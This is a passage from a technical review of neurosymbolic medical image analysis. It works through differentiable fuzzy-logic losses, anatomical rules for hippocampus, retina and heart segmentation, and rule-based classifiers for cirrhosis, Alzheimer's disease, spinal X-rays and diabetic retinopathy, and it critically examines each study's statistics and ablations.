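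Training can raise this truth value in two ways. If the network redraws the region so that $b$ rises to 0.8, the truth value becomes $0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82$. If it instead stops labelling the region as posterior, and $a$ falls to 0.2, the truth value becomes $0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84$. If the region is the posterior hippocampus, the second change is a mistake, yet it produces a slightly higher truth value.

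In practice, training raises $b$ and lowers $a$ at the same time. The rule's truth value rises at a rate of $a$ as $b$ increases and at a rate of $1-b$ as $a$ decreases, here 0.9 and 0.8. If nothing else influences the two numbers, changing them at these rates keeps $a^2 - (1-b)^2$ constant, and the rule becomes completely true at $b = 1$ and $a = \sqrt{0.81 - 0.64} \approx 0.41$. The network would then give the region a probability of 1 of touching the anterior part but less than an even chance of being the posterior part. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes the same effect with the rule that ravens are black. A network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" can end at 0.3 and 1.

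Other formulas for "if" behave differently:

| Formula | Truth at $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.2$ | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 | Raises $b$ and lowers $a$ |
| $\max(1-a,\ b)$ | 0.20 | Raises $b$ only |
| $\min(1-a+b,\ 1)$ | 0.30 | Raises $b$ and lowers $a$ equally |

This choice can matter more than the rules themselves. van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images, and applied rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit" to the rest. Accuracy was 95.2% without rules. With the same rules, it ranged from 77.7% to 96.5% across configurations that took all their formulas from a single family of fuzzy logic. The largest improvement came from non-standard combinations, which don't obey the usual laws of logic. Among the single-family configurations, the product formulas above did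 best, but 92% of their training signal from the implications went into lowering the truth values of conditions and only 8% into raising those of conclusions. Lowering the condition is usually right here, because most pairs of images don't both show a zero. Most patients don't have any given rare finding either, so a similar rule in medicine could teach a network to stop reporting the finding.

Expert labels limit this problem. In the hippocampus study, every training scan has an expert mask, so a network that stops labelling the posterior part gets a lower Dice score. On unlabelled scans, nothing would penalise this omission. Even with labels, a network can sometimes satisfy rules for the wrong reason, as a later section explains.

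An implication also counts as completely true wherever its condition is false, which can inflate a satisfaction score. In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, two of three cases meet the condition, and the conclusion is 0.7 true in one and 0.8 true in the other. The implication averages 0.75 over these two cases but 0.83 over all three, because the irrelevant case counts as 1. A rule about tumours could thus score close to 1 on a collection of mostly healthy scans even if the network broke it in every patient with a tumour.

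### How the rules join the segmentation loss

Many methods add a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss. Bergamin and colleagues instead treat the Dice score as one more formula and combine all four:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \text{SatAgg}(\text{Dice},\ \text{Connected},\ \text{not Nested},\ \text{SimVol})$$

SatAgg, short for aggregated satisfaction, combines the four degrees of truth into one. If it is the smooth minimum with $p = 2$, a batch with a Dice score of 0.85, a connectedness of 0.97 and a score of 1 on the other two rules has a loss of 0.08. If every mask in the batch breaks the nesting rule, the loss rises to 0.51.

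A large loss only helps if the training procedure can calculate how to adjust the network's weights to reduce it. The published nesting test returns true or false, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the result. The test therefore doesn't indicate how to adjust them, unless the study's code uses an unpublished smooth version. The other two anatomical rules have the same problem if the program turns the network's probabilities into a finished mask before measuring distances and counting voxels.

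A rule without a direction can still affect training by changing the weight of the Dice score. In the example above, the pull towards a better Dice score is 0.49 when the nesting rule holds and 0.07 when every mask breaks it. The network would learn much less from batches with nested masks, which might make training steadier or just slower, but would not teach it any anatomy. A control that shuffles the results of the nesting test among the batches could separate the two effects, because it preserves the changes in weight but removes their connection to the masks.

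### Dice scores with and without the rules

The 394 scans come from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of segmentation tasks. Bergamin and colleagues split them into five parts and trained the network five times, each time holding out a different part for evaluation. They repeated this with 25% and 5% of the training scans. The only baseline was the same SwinUNETR without the rules. Neither version used data augmentation, the standard practice of adding rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the training images.

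| Training scans (approx.) | Dice without rules | Dice with rules | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 0.855 ± 0.013 | 0.863 ± 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 79 | 0.833 ± 0.040 | 0.839 ± 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.743 ± 0.112 | 0.772 ± 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the ± values as standard deviations over five independent runs. No gain is as large as its standard error, so the results are compatible with no effect. Comparing the two versions on each held-out part separately would be more sensitive, but Bergamin and colleagues publish only averages. However, the direction of the gains agrees with earlier work. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) reports that studies using LTNs to interpret images have consistently found an improvement over training on data alone.

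Bergamin and colleagues conclude that the rules help most when data are scarce. The gain is largest with 16 scans, but it does not shrink steadily as scans are added, since it is slightly smaller with 79 scans than with 315.

With 16 scans, the rules reduced the spread from 0.112 to 0.032. This difference looks more convincing, but a single failed baseline run could explain it. If the baseline scored 0.79 in four runs and 0.54 in the fifth, it would have an average of 0.74 and a spread of 0.11, almost exactly the published values. It would also beat the rule-trained network's average in four of the five runs. The five individual scores would show whether this happened.

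Networks with smaller training sets also received less training. Every network trained for 100 epochs (passes through its training scans) in batches of four, which gave almost 8,000 updates with 315 scans but only 400 with 16. Bergamin and colleagues suggest that the rules prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its few examples. But a network with 400 updates may not have finished learning. Separating the two explanations would require giving every network the same number of updates. The experiment should also include data augmentation, since hospitals with few scans would use it anyway.

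### Whether the masks obeyed the rules

Bergamin and colleagues measured rule satisfaction directly and included the experts' own masks for comparison, which many studies of this kind don't do. They don't specify which images they used, but the held-out scans are most likely, since the Dice scores come from those.

| Measure | Expert masks | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected (higher is better) | 0.9741 | 0.9744 | 0.9746 |
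| Nested (lower is better) | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.16 |
| Similar volumes (higher is better) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the nesting rule leaves much room for improvement. The drop from 0.43 to 0.34 is the study's best evidence that the rules had an effect, but it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.08. Even with the rules, the network's masks failed the test more than four times as often as the experts' masks.

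The other two rows are more informative about the measures than about the network. Both versions score above the experts on connectedness, so a higher score at this level can't mean better anatomy. Bergamin and colleagues suggest that the volume scores are perfect because the rule is easy to learn from data. A simpler explanation is that the tolerance of 5,000 voxels is so wide that hardly any plausible mask could break the rule.

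These figures also cover only the networks trained on the full training set. The study does not report rule satisfaction for the networks trained on 16 scans, where the rules should matter most.

Better predicates would help, and some of the geometry could be written in the logic instead of the code. The original LTNs treat data as collections of separate items, with no built-in way to represent neighbouring positions. Rinaldi and Serafini have added one, so a rule can refer to adjacent time steps or connected points in a graph. In principle, a designer could then write "no group of anterior voxels has posterior voxels on every side" as a formula that a neurologist could check. Rinaldi and Serafini's examples are sequences, such as short videos of handwritten digits, not medical scans.

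### Penalties and guarantees

Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces violations but does not eliminate them. As with any logic loss, the rules apply only during training, and even then some violations may remain if they allow a better Dice score.

A rule is guaranteed to hold only if something enforces it on every new image. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) distinguishes methods that put rules into the loss from those that build them into the network's structure. In cross-sectional scans of the retina, the layers always have the same order from top to bottom. The network in *Topology guaranteed segmentation of the human retina from OCT* (2018) builds in this rule by predicting the thickness of each layer, never allowing a negative thickness, and adding the thicknesses up to find the boundaries. It therefore cannot put the layers in the wrong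 order, whatever the input. Its average error was 2.82 micrometres, against 2.83 for established methods that enforce the order with a separate graph search, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy.

*SD-RetinaNet* (Fazekas, Aresta and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the boundaries inside the network, working from the bottom up. If a boundary lies below the next deeper one, the network moves it up to the same position. It also deletes any part of a lesion that lies outside the layers where that kind of lesion can occur. These corrections are active during training, so the rest of the network learns with them in place.

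The correction guarantees the order of the boundaries but not their positions. Suppose two boundaries are at rows 105 and 110, counted from the top of the image. The network correctly places the upper one at 105 but places the lower one at 100. The correction then moves the upper boundary to 100 as well. The layers are now in a permitted order, but both boundaries are wrong instead of one.

A program can also repair masks after the network has finished. Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, do this for heart scans, including those of the ACDC collection:

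1. A program checks the mask against 16 criteria. It looks, for instance, for holes in the heart muscle, a second left ventricle, or a left ventricle that touches the right one.
2. If the mask fails, a second network compresses it into 32 numbers.
3. The program moves these numbers to a nearby set that is known to produce a valid shape. It has four million such sets, which Painchaud and colleagues generated from expert masks and filtered with the same criteria.
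4. The second network turns the new numbers back into a mask.

This works with any segmentation network, and the criteria don't have to be differentiable because they aren't used to train it. Painchaud and colleagues report that the repaired masks always meet the criteria and still differ from an expert's by no more than experts differ from each other. They also found that networks trained toward realistic heart shapes with a soft constraint, similar to the logic loss, still produced impossible ones.

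A hard guarantee makes the choice of rule more important, because the network can no longer override a bad one. Painchaud and colleagues used the ACDC training masks to set their thresholds, so that the criteria would accept every clinically relevant shape. But the ACDC patients don't include people with a hole in the wall between the ventricles, which connects the two cavities. For such a patient, the program would close the hole in the mask and hide the defect. The hippocampus rules aren't ready for strict enforcement either. The nesting test flags about 7% of the experts' masks, so a system that rejected or repaired every flagged mask would discard or alter correct ones.

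### Cirrhosis in 19 patients

Using rules to make up for missing data is most attractive with very small datasets. Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026), in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, tested this on MRI scans of 19 patients to decide whether each had cirrhosis, an advanced scarring of the liver. Their classifier is a small neural network that receives measurements from the scans, and they added medical knowledge in three ways.

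**Knowledge-based feature selection** means using medical knowledge to choose which measurements the network receives. The alternative was radiomics, which automatically computes many shape and texture measurements from an image. Among 1,000 measurements unrelated to cirrhosis, about 50 would show a statistically significant link to it by chance, and 19 examples are too few for a network to distinguish these from the real ones. Choosing a few measurements in advance avoids most of these chance links.

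**The logic loss** uses DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics. It reverses the LTN scale, so that 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. As *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains, $x \le y$ becomes $\max(x-y, 0)$, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B". Take an invented rule that if the spleen is larger than 400 mL, the probability of cirrhosis should be at least 0.7. For a patient with a 450 mL spleen and a predicted probability of 0.4, the penalty is

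$$\max(450 - 400,\ 0) \times \max(0.7 - 0.4,\ 0) = 50 \times 0.3 = 15$$

Training can satisfy this rule only by raising the probability. It can't lower the condition, as it could with the hippocampus, because the size of the spleen is a fixed measurement. But the penalty depends on the units. With the volume in litres it would be 0.015, a thousand times smaller, so designers have to put all measurements on a common scale first.

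**Knowledge-guided adversarial training** applies the rules to altered inputs. Adversarial training looks for small changes to an input that make a network fail, then trains the network on the changed input. Mertens and colleagues use their DL2 rules to guide these changes. The network therefore has to satisfy the rules both for the 19 patients' measurements and for measurements close to them.

Feature selection consistently improved on radiomics. The logic loss and the adversarial training added small gains, but Mertens and colleagues report "high instability across folds", meaning that the results varied a lot depending on which patients were used for testing. Feature selection, which uses no logic, therefore gave the most dependable benefit. As in the heart systems of the ACDC competition, medical knowledge guided the choice of what to measure.

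Results from so few patients are almost bound to be unstable. If a study divides 19 patients into five groups, each group has three or four, and one changed diagnosis shifts a group's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Pooling the groups helps only a little. A classifier that gets 16 of 19 patients right has an accuracy of 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 97%. To show at the usual 5% level that one method beats another on the same patients, it would have to correct at least six of the other's diagnoses without adding any errors, an improvement of 32 points. A small gain from a logic loss would not pass this test, even if it were real. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would reduce the noise from training, but not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

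A test on 19 patients can show that the method runs, that rules can be written for real measurements, and whether there is a very large effect, but not how the classifier would perform with another scanner or with a cause of cirrhosis that none of the patients had. The 16 scans in the hippocampus experiment are less limiting than they seem, because an expert labelled every voxel, whereas each cirrhosis patient supplies only one label. The networks in that experiment were also evaluated on about 79 scans at a time.

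Larger liver datasets would allow a much better test. *CirrGuide* (2026) grades cirrhosis severity from MRI scans, with 256 training, 31 validation and 31 test cases. *DINO-Med* (2026) uses scans from several hospitals, covering 360 patients with known stages of liver scarring. Of these patients, 167 are at stage 4, which normally means cirrhosis. Researchers could draw 19 of the 360 patients at random, train with and without the logic loss, and test on the other 341. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how much the rules help on average when a hospital has 19 patients, and how often they make its classifier worse.

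## Clinical rules inside classifiers: Alzheimer's disease, spinal X-rays and unfamiliar data

The cirrhosis study had too few patients to show whether its rules helped. Three larger studies also put clinical knowledge into a classifier, and all report better accuracy than ordinary networks. One covers Alzheimer's disease, one spinal disorders and one mainly diabetic retinopathy. But each system also had patient records, expert annotations or extra networks, any of which can raise accuracy without medical logic. To tell whether the rules helped, researchers have to compare versions with and without them that use the same data and a similar model.

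### How NeuroSymAD gets its rules

*NeuroSymAD* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a brain MRI scan with the patient's record to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. An image network computes two scores from the scan, one for "normal" and one for "Alzheimer's". Rules then raise or lower these scores according to the record.

A language model prepares the rules:

1. A search program retrieves relevant passages from clinical guidelines, research papers and textbooks.
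2. The language model picks out clinical relations in them, such as the rise in risk with age.
3. It rewrites each relation as a formal statement.
4. The system turns the statement into a formula whose numbers training can adjust.

For age, the formula is

$$\delta_{\text{age}} = \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{age} - T_1}{\tau}\right) + \beta\,\max(\text{age} - T_2,\ 0)$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ phases in a risk of $\alpha$ around age $T_1$, and $\tau$ sets how gradually. Each year beyond $T_2$ adds a further $\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 0.5$, $T_1 = 65$, $\tau = 5$, $\beta = 0.02$ and $T_2 = 80$, the rule adds a risk of 0.13 for a 60-year-old and 0.63 for an 86.6-year-old. The system sums the effects of all the rules that apply to a patient, adds this total, $\delta$, to the Alzheimer's score and subtracts $w\delta$ from the normal score, where $w$ is a balancing factor.

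The network first trains on scans alone, then together with the rules. The medical literature determines the shape of each rule, and the patients' data determine its strength. He and colleagues mention no restriction on the sign of $\alpha$. Without one, training could make it negative and reverse a rule such as "risk rises with age". The paper gives only the formula, not the learned values, so a doctor cannot check whether this happened.

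### An error that the rules corrected

The published example is a married woman aged 86.6 with 13 years of education. From her scan, the network gave scores of 1.03 for normal and −0.88 for Alzheimer's, a 13% probability of the disease. Fifteen rules applied to her record. Those for age, smoking, neurological problems and low cognitive performance favored an Alzheimer's diagnosis, while one for the protective effect of marriage favored a normal result. With the rules applied, the scores became −0.79 for normal and 1.99 for Alzheimer's, a 94% probability of the disease, which matched her diagnosis.

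The correction multiplies the odds of disease by $e^{4.69}$, or about 109, and depends only on the record. In this case, the rules came close to deciding the diagnosis without the image, because a person with this record would be classified as normal only if the network's estimated probability of disease was below 1%.

Some of the rules may also rest on a misreading of the patient records, which come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study. One rule raised the woman's risk for "brain injury", but none of the displayed fields specifically records one. The closest match by name is `MH3HEAD`, which ATRI Biostats' documentation of the ADNI data defines as "Head, Eyes, Ears, Nose and Throat", a category that would presumably include hearing loss. Another rule adds risk for current smokers. The smoking field appears to cover former smokers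 too, because field labels posted on the ADNI data forum (2018) include a follow-up question for people who no longer smoke.

The displayed fields are only part of the record, so the brain-injury rule may use another field that records brain injury more directly. If it doesn't, the explanation is faithful to the model, because the rule did change the score, but the woman may never have had a brain injury. A second language-model step then makes this error harder to spot by turning the list of rules into a fluent report that mentions "indicators of neurological stress and brain injury".

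### Five diagnoses merged into two

ADNI's participants fall into five groups: normal cognition, subjective memory complaints, early mild cognitive impairment, late mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. To balance the data, He and colleagues merged the first three into "normal" and the last two into "Alzheimer's". The "Alzheimer's" group therefore includes people who don't have dementia, and the "normal" group includes people with a measurable memory problem.

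The boundary between the two groups falls between early and late impairment. ADNI separates these by memory, which is one standard deviation below the expected level in early impairment and one and a half below in late impairment, according to *A Comparison of Clinical Diagnostic Classification Criteria Used in Longitudinal Cohort Studies* (Villalpando, Leclerc and colleagues, 2025). NeuroSymAD's two-way diagnosis therefore depends heavily on a cut-off in a memory test.

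Some of the data in the rules also helped define the diagnosis. ADNI adjusts its memory cut-offs for education. Someone with 13 years of schooling, like the woman in the example, counts as impaired with a score of 4 or less, whereas someone with 16 years counts as impaired with 8 or less. NeuroSymAD has rules for education and for an "intelligence" score, but He and colleagues don't specify which tests went into that score. If it includes the memory test or the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test that ADNI also used for its diagnoses, the rules use some of the same results that helped determine the diagnosis. This would raise accuracy without making the system better at detecting disease in people who haven't been tested yet. Smoking and marital status don't have this problem because they aren't among ADNI's criteria.

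### Results over ten seeds

He and colleagues trained each system with 10 random seeds, meaning 10 different sets of random choices in training. They added the rules to four image networks:

| Image network | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules | Area under the curve without rules | Area under the curve with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 81.6 ± 1.8% | 83.6 ± 0.8% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
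| Optimised 3D network | 83.3 ± 1.5% | 85.8 ± 2.1% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Dual-attention network | 86.4 ± 1.3% | 87.3 ± 1.1% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| 3D ResNet | 85.7 ± 1.2% | 88.6 ± 1.8% | 93.4% | 92.6% |

Adding the rules raised accuracy for every network, significantly for all but the dual-attention one. The gains were consistent across networks and seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in training. But the networks hardly improved at ranking patients, as the area under the ROC curve changed by less than a point each time and fell for ResNet, the best network. With the rules, ResNet made fewer false Alzheimer's diagnoses and missed slightly more true cases. Raising the cut-off for a positive diagnosis would have a similar effect, so the study should have compared ResNet with the rules to plain ResNet at its best cut-off, chosen on separate data.

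The published scores also raise doubts about the comparisons between networks. If a system has accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share of test patients with the disease must be

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}$$

For the plain DenseNet this gives 49%, and for the plain ResNet 71%. Averaging over seeds could explain small differences, but a gap this wide suggests that the networks were tested on different mixes of patients or that the scores contain errors. The comparison within ResNet looks sounder, because the version with rules also gives 71%. For the dual-attention network, the paper reports a significant rise in F1 from 88.5 to 89.8, but the plain network's precision and recall imply an F1 of 89.9, which would leave no improvement.

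### Was it the rules or the records?

None of the four plain networks received the patient's record. ResNet's 2.9-point gain therefore comes from comparing a scan alone with a scan plus the record, and a doctor would also expect to do better with both.

Records can carry a lot of information without any image. *Learning Cognitive-Test-Based Interpretable Rules for Prediction and Early Diagnosis of Dementia* describes rules that use cognitive tests to predict which ADNI participants with mild impairment will get worse, with an area under the curve of 0.904. *LearnAD* learns its rules from MRI data alone. Its best version matched a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, and did slightly worse than random forests and graph networks. Without extra data, the rules made the classifier readable but not more accurate than its strongest competitors. Both results make the records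 a plausible source of NeuroSymAD's gain, though neither is conclusive because the tasks differ.

Three versions of the system would separate the two causes:

- ResNet with the scan only
- ResNet plus a small ordinary network that reads the record
- ResNet plus the rules, which read the same record

Any gain from adding the ordinary network would come from the data. If the rules then outperformed that network, the improvement would come from the medical knowledge. He and colleagues published only the versions without the ordinary network.

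A larger model is a less likely explanation, since each rule adds only a few parameters, a negligible number compared with those in a 3D image network. Longer training is more of a concern, because NeuroSymAD trained for 30 epochs on scans and another 30 with the rules, and the paper doesn't specify whether the plain networks were also trained for the extra 30.

### SpineNeuroSym and monotonic rules

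*Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* (Kaveevorayan, Pitakaso and colleagues, 2026) describes SpineNeuroSym, a model trained on 1,613 X-rays from one hospital in Thailand. It uses no patient records, which removes the main uncertainty in NeuroSymAD. The model sorts X-rays into six categories: spondylolisthesis (a vertebra that has slipped out of line), infection, spondyloarthropathy (inflammatory disease of the spine and nearby joints), normal neck, normal upper back and normal lower back.

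A network locates the vertebrae and discs. Radiologists had marked these in at most 15% of the images, and general facts about spines, such as the order and smooth spacing of vertebrae, guide the network on the rest. A program then calculates four measurements:

| Measurement | Calculation | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slip ratio | Horizontal distance between the centres of neighbouring vertebrae, divided by the width of a vertebra | Spondylolisthesis |
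| Disc asymmetry | Difference between a disc's left and right heights, divided by their average | Infection |
| Sacroiliac asymmetry | Difference in spacing between the left and right joints that connect the spine to the pelvis | Spondyloarthropathy |
| Curvature | Angle between the directions of the spine at two vertebrae | Abnormal curvature |

The rules are monotonic. If a measurement gets worse and everything else stays the same, the risk of the related disease must not fall. For the slip ratio $s$ and the network's output $f$ for spondylolisthesis, this means

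$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s} \ge 0$$

Unlike a threshold, a monotonic rule doesn't require anyone to choose a cutoff for slip size. Small measurement errors also affect it less, because there is no value at which the result suddenly changes.

A training penalty enforces the rules. For a slope $g$, the penalty is $-\mu \log g$, which grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. With $\mu = 0.1$, the penalty is 0 for a slope of 1, 0.23 for a slope of 0.1 and 0.46 for a slope of 0.01. The penalty is stricter than the rule, since a flat relation obeys the rule but gets an infinite penalty. The logarithm is also undefined for negative slopes, so the formula alone can't correct a network that starts out breaking the rule. Kaveevorayan and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

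### What the spinal ablation isolates

In five-fold cross-validation, SpineNeuroSym reached 89.4% accuracy, against 85.6% for the best of eight baselines. Kaveevorayan and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.4% | 0.941 |
| Without the monotonic rules | 85.7% | 0.912 |
| Without the measurements | 86.1% | 0.917 |
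| Without synthetic X-rays | 86.4% | 0.919 |
| Plain convolutional network | 82.3% | 0.885 |
| Best baseline (GAT-Mamba) | 85.6% | 0.913 |

An image generator makes the synthetic X-rays by altering the geometry of real ones, for instance by moving a slipped vertebra further out of place, to provide examples of rare conditions.

Removing the rules lowers accuracy by 3.7 points. The version without them uses the same X-rays, measurements and synthetic images, and its network is the same size because the rules are applied only as a training penalty. The comparison therefore largely excludes extra data and a larger model as explanations for the difference, and no comparison in the NeuroSymAD study does this. The full system's accuracy varied by 2.1 points between folds. If the other versions varied about as much, a difference of 3.7 points is probably more than chance, though the paper gives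 no significance test for the ablation.

Without measurements, the system has no slip ratio to apply a rule to, so removing the measurements should also disable the rules. Yet the version without measurements did 0.4 points better than the one that lost only the rules. The difference is probably noise rather than a sign that measurements are slightly harmful without rules, and the study can't show how much the measurements contribute by themselves.

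The ablation also can't show that the medical content of the rules was responsible for the improvement. Any penalty that discourages erratic behaviour can help a network trained on 1,613 images. Training a version with medically meaningless rules, such as one linking slip ratio to infection, would test this. If that version also gained three or four points, the improvement would not depend on the rules being anatomically correct.

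The comparison with outside methods is weaker because none of them was designed specifically for spines. GAT-Mamba was designed to predict how steel frames respond to earthquakes. Other baselines come from research on plant diseases, water quality and vehicle recognition, and one comes from work on chest X-rays. Kaveevorayan and colleagues did retrain them all on the spinal images.

A much simpler method may be more accurate. According to the paper, discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, classified 91.2% of cases correctly "using indices alone", meaning the four measurements, compared with 89.4% for the full system. The paper doesn't specify whether this analysis covered all six categories or used separate test images, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, the system with the graph network, image generator and rules was less accurate than discriminant analysis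 of the four measurements.

Some of the accuracy may also come from recognising the body part, because the normal categories are divided by region and the disease categories are not. If few of the diseased images show the neck, a network can score well by labelling every neck image normal.

### Obeying the rules with a wrong diagnosis

Kaveevorayan and colleagues measured rule satisfaction as "directional consistency", the share of cases in which the predicted risk moves the right way when a measurement changes:

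| Rule | Vision transformer | GAT-Mamba | SpineNeuroSym |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slip, higher risk of spondylolisthesis | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| More sacroiliac asymmetry, higher risk of spondyloarthropathy | 69% | 78% | 95% |
| Larger angle, higher risk of abnormal curvature | 71% | 79% | 94% |

SpineNeuroSym's predictions follow the rules far more often than the baselines' do. The table doesn't include SpineNeuroSym without the rules, so it can't show whether the penalty or the measurements caused the difference. It is also unclear what the last row measures, because abnormal curvature isn't one of the six diagnoses.

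Even a network that followed a monotonic rule with 100% consistency could misdiagnose patients, because the rule constrains only whether the predicted risk rises or falls with a measurement, not how high the risk is. Suppose three patients have slip ratios of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, and a network gives them a 2%, 8% and 20% risk of spondylolisthesis. These predictions follow the rule because the risk rises with the slip ratio. But the network would classify all three patients as healthy, including the two with ratios above 0.25, which Kaveevorayan and colleagues treat as a sign of the disease.

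The measurement can also be wrong because the lower back normally curves, which often puts one vertebra slightly in front of the next without any slip. If the centres of two neighbouring vertebrae are 40 mm apart on a line that leans 15 degrees from the vertical, their horizontal distance is about 10 mm. For a vertebra 35 mm wide, the published formula gives a slip ratio of 0.30. A network that follows the rule would raise its risk estimate for a healthy spine. But the system's slip ratios agreed closely with expert measurements on 200 X-rays, so the program may correct for the tilt.

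Sometimes the rule is wrong. Ankylosing spondylitis, a common form of spondyloarthropathy, typically damages both sacroiliac joints. If it starts on one side, the asymmetry rises at first and then falls once the other joint is similarly damaged. The rule prevents this fall from raising the predicted risk, even though the disease has got worse. The network could still detect the damage in other parts of the image. Kaveevorayan and colleagues acknowledge that monotonic rules may fit unusual cases poorly, but this problem arises in the typical course of a disease.

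Five radiologists read 50 X-rays with and without SpineNeuroSym, and their average confidence was higher with the system, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.6. The paper doesn't report whether their diagnoses became more accurate, so they may have become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Blurred and noisy X-rays

No X-rays from a second hospital were available to test SpineNeuroSym's reliability. Kaveevorayan and colleagues instead degraded 200 of their own:

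| Image quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 89.4% |
| Moderate noise | 84.2% |
| Mild blur | 86.9% |
| Severe blur | 77.1% |
| Moderate combined degradation | 74.8% |

A single run on 200 images can only give accuracies in steps of half a percentage point, and none of these figures fits, so they are presumably averages over several runs. Moderate combined degradation lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, almost four times the system's lead over GAT-Mamba. Kaveevorayan and colleagues found the measurements particularly sensitive to blur, because the program can no longer detect the edges of the vertebrae.

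The baselines did not go through the same test. They may have declined even more, or less, if they depend less on sharp edges.

### XAI-MeD: lesion detectors and a tree of classifiers

Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) designed XAI-MeD for unfamiliar data and rare conditions, and applied it to diabetic retinopathy and epilepsy. Its main strength is that it was tested on images from other institutions.

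Experts first state their knowledge as simple propositions, such as "the image contains a haemorrhage", and combine them into a rule for each class. The system gives every proposition a degree of satisfaction $s_i$ and adds these up with learned weights:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

A weighted sum shows how much each finding contributes, but it doesn't preserve the logic of the rule. If a diagnosis requires two findings and only one is present, the "and" of the earlier fuzzy systems gives 0, while a sum with equal weights gives 0.5.

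For retinal photographs, the medical knowledge consists mostly of lesion measurements. A detector called YOLOv11 finds haemorrhages and exudates, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicts the grade from these lesions and other clinical features. Because experts choose what to measure but XGBoost learns from data how the measurements relate to the grade, this approach is closer to the feature selection in the cirrhosis study than to a written SWRL rule.

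The complete system has ten classifiers. For each of the five grades, one vision transformer and one lesion-based classifier predict whether the eye has that grade. An algorithm arranges the classifiers in a decision tree. At each branch, it chooses the one that most reduces the imbalance between common and rare classes. In the published tree, transformers handle grades 0, 1 and 3, and lesion-based classifiers handle grades 2 and 4. GPT-4 then writes an explanation from the diagnosis and the lesion features.

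### Results on photographs from other sources

Urooj and colleagues used four public collections of retinal photographs: APTOS, EyePACS, Messidor and Messidor-2. In the harder test, they trained on one collection and tested on the other three. The last row below averages the four published results:

| Training collection | Transformer alone | Lesion knowledge alone | Combined | Best published method |
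|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 53.9% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 58.6% |
| Messidor | 57.0% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| Messidor-2 | 41.1% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 62.1% |
| EyePACS | 50.6% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Average | 50.7% | 62.3% | 63.6% | 59.8% |

The combined system beat the best published method in three of four cases, by 3.8 points on average. It beat its own transformer by almost 13 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the lesion-based classifiers. Combining them with the transformer added only 1.3 points. The lesion-based classifiers' advantage makes medical sense, because a haemorrhage is the same finding whatever camera took the picture, whereas a network trained on whole images can learn the colours and sharpness of one camera.

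In the other test, the system trained on three collections and graded the fourth. It averaged 68.0%, against 65.5% for the best published method and 61.2% for the transformer alone. The abstract's claim of a 6% gain on unfamiliar data fits the comparison with the transformer, but the gain over the best published method is 2.5 points. When APTOS was the unfamiliar collection, the combined system did worse than lesion knowledge alone, scoring 53.1% against 60.7%.

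Two features of the collections make these figures look better than they are. Nearly three quarters of EyePACS photographs show no retinopathy, so a program that called every eye healthy would almost match the combined system's 74.8% on that collection. Messidor-2 includes more than a thousand photographs from the original Messidor collection, so the two are not independent sources. The published methods had the same advantages, so the comparison with them is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

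In the paper's ablation, Urooj and colleagues overstate the accuracy of the combined system trained on APTOS. They give its average as 72.8%, which is the result on EyePACS alone. The average over the three test collections is 59.2%. The system's best accuracy on retinal grading was 84%, but whatever the cause of its advantage, a hospital with a different camera should not expect that figure.

### Rare grades and seizure zones

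Severe and proliferative retinopathy are rare in screening but matter most. On unfamiliar data, Urooj and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Grade | Transformer alone | Combined system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (severe) | 45.2% | 56.0% | 10.8 points |
| 4 (proliferative) | 51.8% | 62.4% | 10.6 points |

Gains of this size would be valuable, but an F1 of 56% is still low. If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss 44% of eyes with severe disease. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately. For the rare grades, it compares the system only with its own transformer and omits the scores of the lesion-based classifiers alone, which accounted for most of the system's overall performance.

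The medical explanation for these gains is incomplete. In the published tree, a transformer classifies grade 3, so lesion knowledge can help there only indirectly, by filtering out eyes with other grades. New blood vessels define grade 4, but the paper's example propositions omit them and include retinal thickness, which an ordinary photograph can't measure.

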